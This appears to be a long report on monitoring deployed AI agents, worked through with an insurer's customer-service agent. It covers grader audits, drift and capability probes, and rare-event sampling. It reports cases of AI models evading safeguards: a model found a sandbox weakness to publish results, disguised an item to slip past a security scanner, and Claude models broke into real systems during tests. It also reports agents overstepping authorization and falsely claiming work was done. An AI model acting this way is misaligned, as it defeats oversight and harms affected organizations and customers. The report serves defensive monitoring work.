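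Staff would receive about 33 real cases a day. At 15 minutes each, that is roughly one person's full-time work. Most customers would have a valid claim long before their deadline.

The database cannot reveal other misleading statements, such as an agent saying "I checked your policy" when it never opened the policy. To find these, an AI grader can read a random sample of 10,000 conversations with their tool logs. The grader should quote each doubtful claim, cite the relevant log entry, and mark the claim as contradicted or unsupported.

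People then need to measure the grader's errors. Suppose it flags 300 conversations for contradicted claims. Reviewers label all 300, plus 1,000 random conversations that it did not flag, without knowing which ones it flagged.

| Grader's verdict | Conversations | Labeled by people | Contradicted claims found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 1,000 | 10 | 97 |

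The grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 240 ÷ 300, or 80%. Its recall, the share of misleading conversations that it catches, is about 240 ÷ 337, or 71%. The estimated rate of misleading conversations is 3.4%, above the 3.0% that the grader flagged. Recall is less certain than precision because ten cases in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which would put recall between 57% and 84%.

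Labeling 1,300 conversations would take about 43 hours at two minutes each, and longer if reviewers had to study the logs. Two people should label some of the same conversations, because human labels contain errors too. The insurer should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the agent or the grader.

The insurer should also keep the database check out of any tuning. If engineers rewrite the agent's instructions and the grader's flags fall by half, but 1,000 confirmations a month still have no matching claim, the agent is misleading as many customers about their filings as before.

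## Detecting changes in what a system can do

An agent that reports its actions honestly can still gain the ability to do things that nobody approved. The insurer could easily miss this, because most monitoring tools are designed to detect other kinds of change.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example at the insurer | How staff can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | After a hurricane, far more customers ask about floods | Compare this month's questions with those from a normal period |
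| The relation between inputs and correct answers | The insurer stops covering hail, so the right answer to an old question is now "no" | Score answers against the current policies |
| The quality of the output | An update makes the agent forget what the customer said earlier | Score the same tasks before and after the update |
| Capability or persistence | An agent that used to give up on a locked file now tries other tools until one works | Give the agent tasks that it should fail or refuse |

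Data drift is a change in a system's inputs, and concept drift is a change in the correct answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies both terms to language models and warns that a new model version, prompt or document collection can alter a product's behavior without any visible change to its code.

Ordinary drift tools compare recent data with a reference, either by measuring how much inputs or outputs have changed or by scoring answers against known correct ones. This can reveal new inputs, outdated answers and falling quality. Concept drift is harder to detect because someone has to supply new correct answers, which may be why only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed include monitoring for it.

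Outcome-only monitoring cannot detect a new capability until the agent uses it. Naveed and colleagues sort what people monitor into 15 properties, none of which is newly gained capability. The closest is safety, which covers harmful behavior and policy violations, but staff can count those only after they happen.

### Why the business metric can stay flat or rise

A more persistent agent will probably solve more customers' problems and also get into more files that it should leave alone.

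Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 simulated tasks. Each task had a permitted route that took some effort and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authorization. In one example, an agent had all the information it needed to draft an email but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Models that completed more tasks generally overstepped more often, as these four show:

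| Model | Tasks completed | Runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% |

If a company switched from the larger Qwen model to the smaller one, its completion rate would rise by 0.6 points, while overstepping would rise by 17 points. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overstepped, but it completed only 26% of its tasks even when it stayed within its authorization. A company that relies on a weak model may be safe mainly because the model is weak, and it would lose that protection when it upgraded.

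These rates do not predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues put a temptation in every task. The agents usually did not have to overstep, since at least one model succeeded within the rules on 86% of the tasks analyzed. However, a person who checked 20 of the tasks found the permitted route workable in only 14, so some agents may have had no good alternative.

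### OpenAI's long-running model

A similar problem occurred in real use at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of employees and monitored their use.

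Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one evaluation, it found a better way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub.

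OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the item that had triggered the scanner and tried again. OpenAI explains that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. Controls that judge one action at a time can therefore miss the problem. A reviewer who read the whole record would have found it easily, because the model wrote that it was getting around the scanner.

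The insurer's agent could do something similar with ordinary permissions. Suppose it is allowed to search by address, open files and send emails. If it does all three to tell a customer about a neighbor's claim, it breaches the neighbor's privacy even though each action was permitted. A monitor has to read the whole session to notice the breach. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, agents tended to collect unnecessary data between 20% and 50% of the way through a run and to go beyond the requested task later, so a reviewer should not read only the end.

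OpenAI had not anticipated any of this in its existing evaluations, and it paused access. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

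The account gives no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat its misconduct in the replays. OpenAI gave a low severity rating to every action the safeguards missed. One was a command to kill every process the model could on one machine. It did nothing only because it timed out, so an outside reviewer might have rated it more severe.

### How a loss of quality differs

When quality falls, users usually complain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming agent in March and April 2026 to three changes:

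| Change | Time in use | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 34 days | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 15 days | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful |
| An instruction to write less | 4 days | Coding quality fell |

The bug got past Anthropic's human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product. Engineers then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. A 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set during the investigation.

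The reduced reasoning was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which the company accepted in exchange for speed, but users disagreed with that tradeoff.

Users' reports exposed the decline, but slowly. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March and at first had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall decline looked inconsistent. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults.

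*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an earlier case, which Anthropic described in a 2025 postmortem. It involved three bugs, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

Complaints are a much poorer safeguard against a gain in capability, because people rarely know that an agent has wrongly opened their files.

### Keeping a change log and a probe set

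Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for companies that use a model they do not control. The company writes down how the model must behave, groups its tests by type of risk, and reviews an update if any group misses its threshold. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the code for complex tasks must pass its tests, and there must be no security violations.

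The insurer can extend this procedure to cover new capabilities:

1. Log every change to the model, prompt, tools, memory and permissions.
2. Keep a fixed set of probes, or test tasks, including some that the agent should be unable or unwilling to do.
3. Run the probes after every change and also on a schedule.
4. Set a threshold in advance that triggers a new review of the agent's approval.

A log of model versions alone would be too narrow, since none of Anthropic's three changes altered the model itself. The insurer's log should cover at least these items:

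| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Vendor, version and settings, such as the amount of reasoning |
| Prompt | Every edit to the agent's standing instructions |
| Tools | New tools, and changes to existing ones |
| Memory | What the agent keeps from earlier messages, and which documents it can search |
| Permissions | Which files it can open and what it can do without approval |
| Control software | The program that runs the agent's steps |

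Changes to tools are easy to overlook because other companies often make those changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests for eight kinds of change, including new software versions, data formats and login methods. Changing the control software can also change how an agent behaves. When Cao and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a program that plans the work before carrying it out, the agent overstepped in 8% of runs, down from 61%. But its success rate in the runs that stayed within the rules also fell, from 94% to 23%.

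The probe set should include ordinary tasks, to detect a loss of quality, and forbidden ones. In some forbidden tasks, the permission system should block the agent from opening the file. In others, the agent can open the file but should decline because the customer has no right to it. Keeping these groups separate helps staff see whether the permission system or the agent's restraint has weakened.

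Staff should run the probes on a copy of the system with fictional customers and no internet connection, because agents have broken into real systems during tests (see "Turning warnings into decisions"). They should judge success from the file-access log instead of the agent's own report. They should also record failed attempts and how long the agent keeps trying. The probes need to last as long as real sessions can, because a 30-minute test would have ended before OpenAI's model found its way out of the sandbox.

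The open questions that Rao and colleagues list from the NIST workshops include how often to repeat such tests and what should trigger them. If each probe cost $0.10, a daily run of 400 would cost the insurer $40, which seems affordable.

### An example: access to forbidden accounts

Suppose the insurer has 400 probes in which a customer tries to get information from someone else's account. Before an update, the agent opens the forbidden account in 8 of them, or 2%. After the update, it does so in 32, or 8%, while the resolution rate stays at 80%.

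To check whether chance could explain the increase, an analyst can divide the difference by its standard error:

- Combined success rate: (8 + 32) ÷ 800 = 0.05
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0154
- Difference in standard errors: (0.08 − 0.02) ÷ 0.0154 = 3.9

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 10,000 comparisons. The insurer should therefore reopen the agent's approval, even though its business metric has not changed.

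This calculation treats the 400 results as independent. If the insurer had instead written 40 probes and run each ten times, the results within each group of ten would be similar. In the worst case, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

The insurer can learn more by comparing the two versions probe by probe. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends measuring the share of requests for which an update changes the type of outcome, such as answering or refusing. Suppose the agent newly succeeded on 30 forbidden probes and stopped succeeding on six. The success rate would rise by six points, but the outcome would have changed on 36 probes, or 9%. Staff should read those 36 transcripts first. The comparison would also reveal changes that cancel out in the average.

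Failed attempts help explain the increase. Suppose the old version tried to open a forbidden account in 40 probes and succeeded in eight. If the new version also tried in 40 but succeeded in 32, a barrier has probably weakened, or the agent has become better at getting past it. If it tried in 160 and succeeded in 32, it succeeds at the same rate as before but tries four times as often. Engineers might fix a weak barrier by repairing the permission system, while a more persistent agent might need different instructions or a different model. They can narrow down the cause by undoing the logged changes one at a time in the copy.

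Suppose the insurer sets its review threshold at 16 successes out of 400. If the true rate were 2%, a daily run would cause about three false alarms a year. A rise to 8% would almost certainly trigger a review on the first run, but a rise to 4% would do so only about half the time. For the most serious actions, such as changing a customer's bank details, a single success should trigger a review.

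A set of 400 probes is enough here because the agent rarely succeeds on forbidden probes at first. But if the agent normally passed 80% of ordinary tasks, the insurer would need about 2,800 probes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points, though comparing the two versions' results probe by probe could reduce that number.

The 8% describes how the agent responds to difficult tests, not how often it opens the wrong account in real conversations. "Finding rare behavior by sampling and screening" explains how to estimate that rate.

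### Changes that vendors do not announce

A change log can include only changes the insurer knows about. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 online model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. They found none in the 19 services from OpenAI. When they asked four other companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

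Every hour, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible first pieces of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. At the prices they used, this would cost about $0.14 a year for one service, but only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace disclosed the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for disclosed probabilities by looking for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies. Even a small change to the model can then alter how often each reply appears.

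A company can also compare the answers themselves. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent a fixed set of prompts every few hours, 800 short requests in all. In controlled tests, their system detected four of five kinds of change on the next run. It needed 18 runs to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. In real use, the system flagged a change at one vendor, and the vendor confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

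As that case shows, these methods also detect harmless changes, and they do not show whether a changed service has gained a dangerous ability. They may also raise too many alarms to be useful. In November 2025, one vendor's version of a model triggered an alarm on nearly every run, while the version from the model's developer triggered none. The insurer could run a cheap check every hour and its full probe set whenever the check detects a lasting change.

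### Old probes and unforeseen abilities

Probes also become less useful over time. The insurer's forms and tools change, engineers learn which tests their updates must pass, and a model may come to recognize the tests. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of probes and a fresh one. Fresh probes have no earlier results for comparison, so the insurer should also run them on the old version and keep that version available until the review is over.

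A more basic problem is that people can write probes only for abilities they have thought of. Chishti and colleagues wrote their tests by hand, based on the failures they expected, and say that nobody has a principled way to measure how much of a model's behavior such a set covers. The benchmark by Cao and colleagues has a similar gap because it counts only the violations its designers listed. A very capable model might find unlisted violations and look better behaved than it is.

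OpenAI drew the same conclusion from its incident and now pairs testing with limited, monitored releases. The insurer could give an updated agent 1% of its conversations for a week, which is roughly 2,300 conversations. During that week, software would flag any action the agent has never taken before, such as using two tools in a new combination or contacting an unfamiliar website. Most of these actions would probably be harmless. Staff could turn the others into probes before giving the agent the rest of the conversations.

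## Finding rare behavior by sampling and screening

Suppose that the insurer's agent reveals one customer's medical details to another in one of every 100,000 real conversations, or ten times a month. To find these cases, a person or a program has to read the conversations. A file-access log would not be enough, because the agent often has a good reason to open several accounts, such as those of a family that shares a policy.

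The resolution rate would not reveal these cases. Even if all ten lowered it, staff would need about two million months of data to notice the drop, according to the formula in "Checking whether a business metric can reveal a given hazard".

### Why a small rate can affect many people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress, listed below. The last column applies these shares to the 800 million weekly users reported in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

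| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had not changed, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning. Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), posted in April, still used the October figures.

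These are counts of people who may be in distress, not of harmful answers or of people whom ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad answer. Clinicians who rated the model's responses to such users agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

The measured rate also depends on whether reviewers count users or messages. The share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with such signs, because most of these users' messages show none. A reviewer who reads isolated messages may miss a problem that builds up over weeks.

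### How many conversations reviewers have to read

If a behavior occurs in a share p of conversations and reviewers read n of them at random, then:

**chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A single conversation is free of the behavior with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers read a random 1% of a month's conversations, or 10,000. Their chance of seeing at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%. At three minutes per conversation, they would spend 500 hours and usually find nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read about 300,000 conversations.

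A review that finds nothing still puts a limit on the rate. Setting the chance of no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

**95% upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the insurer's reviewers found no cases in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 disclosures a month. That is 30 times the actual number, so a manager who reads "no cases found" should ask how many conversations the reviewers read.

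Both formulas require reviewers to choose conversations at random and recognize every case. Reviewers who read only weekday conversations would learn little about weekend ones. If reviewers recognize a share r of cases, the upper bound becomes 3 ÷ (r × n), so reviewers who miss half of all disclosures could rule out only rates above 0.06%.

### Screening every conversation

The insurer could instead have an AI model screen all 1,000,000 conversations and send suspicious ones to people. Suppose the screen catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations:

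- Real cases flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- Review time: 1,009 × 3 minutes = about 50 hours

Fewer than one flag in 100 would be a real case, even though the screen correctly classifies 99.9% of ordinary conversations. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

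The false-alarm rate determines most of the review time. Catching all ten disclosures would add only three minutes of review, but wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations would add about 500 hours. If an organization doesn't have enough reviewers, screening every conversation may just produce a backlog. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

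A second, more careful AI grader could reduce the work. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real cases, people would have about 108 conversations to read, which would take a little over five hours. But if the two graders tend to misjudge the same conversations, the second will clear a smaller share of the false alarms than it did in testing.

False alarms also distort estimates of the rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing company, measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of all detections are false. They give a standard correction:

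**true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

For the insurer, the formula gives the right answer of 1 in 100,000 only if someone knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If that rate is 0.1% but staff believe it is 0.101%, the formula gives a negative number of disclosures. Chance also moves the number of false alarms up or down by about 32 in a typical month, so a doubling of the real cases from nine to 18 would not show in the total number of flags. The insurer therefore has to count the cases that people confirm.

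The screen's 90% catch rate is hard to verify as well. The conversations it doesn't flag contain about one missed disclosure a month. If reviewers read 10,000 of these conversations and found nothing, the screen could still be missing 300 disclosures. The insurer can plant fictional disclosures in copies of real conversations and count how many the screen flags, but the screen may do better on these than on real disclosures of a kind nobody anticipated.

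### Reading the riskiest conversations more often

Risk-weighted sampling is a compromise between random review and full screening. A program gives each item a risk score, and a higher score makes an item more likely to be reviewed. Analysts then weight each reviewed item to offset its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate of how often the behavior occurs unbiased.

Pinterest has used this method every day for more than a year. According to Dobi and colleagues, an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and its risk score. A small minimum chance allows even items with very low scores to enter the sample. An AI model then labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on complaints would have reached different estimates.

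Suppose the insurer's program marks 50,000 conversations a month as high-risk, perhaps because the customer mentions another person's account, and those conversations contain eight of the ten disclosures. If reviewers read 8,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 950,000, their chance of finding at least one disclosure rises to about 75%.

Each disclosure in the high-risk group would count as 50,000 ÷ 8,000, or 6.25 cases, and each in the low-risk group would count as 475. The estimate is right on average, but in any one month it could be far off. If reviewers found a single disclosure among the low-risk conversations, the estimate would jump to at least 475.

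| Design | Conversations people read | Hours | Disclosures found, on average | Chance of finding any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% sample | 10,000 | 500 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Risk-weighted sample | 10,000 | 500 | 1.3 | 75% |
| Full screening | About 1,009 | 50 | 9 | Nearly 100% |

Full screening finds the most disclosures for the least human work, but the insurer must pay to run the screen on a million conversations. The screen also finds only what it was designed to detect, and a poor risk score can steer reviewers away from the real cases. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the data into groups and weighting by risk within each group, which limits the damage from unreliable scores.

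The insurer should probably screen every conversation for a few severe, well-defined hazards and also have people read 1,000 random conversations a month. Reading the random sample would take another 50 hours. The sample would almost never contain a disclosure, but it would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one case of any behavior that occurs in 0.3% of conversations, including behavior nobody had listed. "Making the case for monitoring with no early payoff" covers how much money the insurer should spend to prevent a rare disclosure.

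### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Sampling and screening live traffic can find a behavior only after customers have been exposed to it. To estimate rates before release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed old conversations with new models:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next response.
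3. An automated audit searched the responses for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. AI graders counted known kinds of misbehavior, and the share of responses with each kind became the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model, so that the researchers could compare the forecast with the actual rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine included false claims about finished work.

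The replayed conversations seemed realistic to the models. GPT-5.2 took 5.1% of them for tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories in each of three releases), the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

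The simulation also predicted whether misbehavior would become more or less common. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold in disallowed content, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, got seven right. Three of their six misses were for extremist content, where every version had passed every test and the tests therefore predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts right in 16.

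### Where the simulation failed

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the misuse of a browser tool described in "Recording signs of deception". The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from the previous model's rate of 11, but the rate rose.

Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main difference it suspected.

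The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the planned statistical test gave no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66).

The 0.91 correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehavior are about 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. The published GPT-5.4 rates have a calculated correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

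The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong about large changes, and nobody knows in advance which categories will have them. Still, a safety team most needs to anticipate large changes.

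Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions, which lets others check their work. They filed the first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after the release but before looking at the real results. They later found two mistakes in the comparison figures. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation compare less favorably with both the difficult prompts and the no-change forecast, and they reported the weaker results.

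The insurer could replay its own conversations in the same way before an update, as long as the new agent could not reach live records. OpenAI has tested a way to do this on about 120,000 sessions of its programming agent, using a second model to simulate the results of tool calls. When that model had access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, an AI judge could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

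An outside auditor without private data can use public conversations instead. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

Replaying conversations does not help much with extremely rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, its chance of appearing is about 9.5%, the same as the insurer's chance of finding a disclosure in its 1% sample.

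A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has not yet produced a harmful answer may still do so. Researchers can learn more from each prompt by estimating how likely that is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and to 74% at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times.

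Sampling ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, the original rate is about 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of this size with only 500 samples.

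They also found that small changes in wording can have a large effect. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. For one rewording of the question, the chance was 19%, so a test that used only the original wording would have badly understated the risk.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so the insurer could not use it on a closed model. It also relies on an AI judge to recognize harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not write out their reasoning before answering.

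Even if no single prompt is very risky, many prompts together can be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt has its own probability:

**1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

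Jones and colleagues also forecast the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against how rare such scores are. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to rarer prompts. Here is an invented example:

| How rare the prompt is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
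|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here one-third, each time prompts become ten times rarer. Testing 1,000 prompts in this example would probably produce no harmful answers, but the developer would learn that a few prompts in a large deployment could be dangerous.

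In their main tests, Jones and colleagues tried to get Anthropic's models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence per substance, which leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

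### What extrapolation assumes

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The points must continue along a straight line well beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of prompts that turn out to be riskiest. If a dangerous kind of prompt would appear in a million conversations but is too rare to appear in a test of a thousand, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast may be much too low.

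Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

The two studies' results probably differ because of their prompts. Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 prompts for each substance from a single instruction and then divided them at random, so the test prompts closely resembled the rest. Prompts from real users are more varied. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the kinds of prompts between testing and deployment, and note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt to it.

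Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that forecasts about them become more accurate. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, so for now a buyer should treat a low forecast as weak reassurance and a high one as a reason to investigate.

### What no sample can settle

Some behavior appears only under conditions that have not yet occurred. Suppose that, after a hurricane, the insurer's agent would give any customer's address to a caller who claimed to be a rescue worker. In a year without hurricanes, the insurer could check all 12 million conversations and find no such case. The formula would put the rate below one in four million, but only for years without hurricanes. After the first hurricane, the agent could give out addresses this way hundreds of times in a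 day.

More data from ordinary months would not help. Someone has to think of the condition first, and then the insurer has to create it in a copy of the system, for example by adding a fictional disaster to its forbidden-account probes. Replaying old conversations has the same limit. Williams and colleagues warn that it may not bring out risks that come from a new model's added abilities.

A sample also cannot reveal a fault that the grader never recognizes. For such a fault, r is zero in the formula 3 ÷ (r × n), so no number of clean results puts an upper limit on its rate.

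OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of responses. Their conclusion assumes that the audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times, but there is only weak support for this (see "Recording signs of deception"). Even if the assumption is correct, the audit could miss behavior as rare as the insurer's disclosures, which occurred at a rate of 0.001%.

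The insurer can test its graders by planting faults they were not designed to find, and can ask people who did not write the grading instructions to read some of the random sample. When it reports a clean result, it should state how many conversations were checked, when they took place and which faults the graders have been shown to catch. For example, if reviewers found no disclosures in 10,000 random conversations from September, the insurer could say with 95% confidence that disclosures its reviewers would recognize occurred in fewer than 0.03% of that month's conversations.

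## Turning warnings into decisions

Storing transcripts reduces risk only if someone reads them and acts on what they find. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. It already had the transcripts, the oldest of which was about seven months old.

### Break-ins during Claude's evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking skill in which each model received a fictional scenario and had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on another machine. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the machines connected. In a few runs, the models attacked real systems. A score that counts captured flags would not show where a model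 had looked for them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a real system |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to search its transcripts and stops its hacking tests |
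| July 24 | Anthropic has found three incidents among 141,006 runs |
| July 27 | Anthropic contacts the affected organizations; the two it can reach had noticed nothing |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

The search found the first three incidents within a day, so they were not hard to recognize once someone looked. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

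The search also missed the January incident at first. Anthropic had used AI agents to gather the relevant transcripts quickly, and they left out the batch that contained it. Staff found the batch in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found no other case as severe. An auditor should therefore ask how an organization knows it has all the relevant records, as well as what it found in them.

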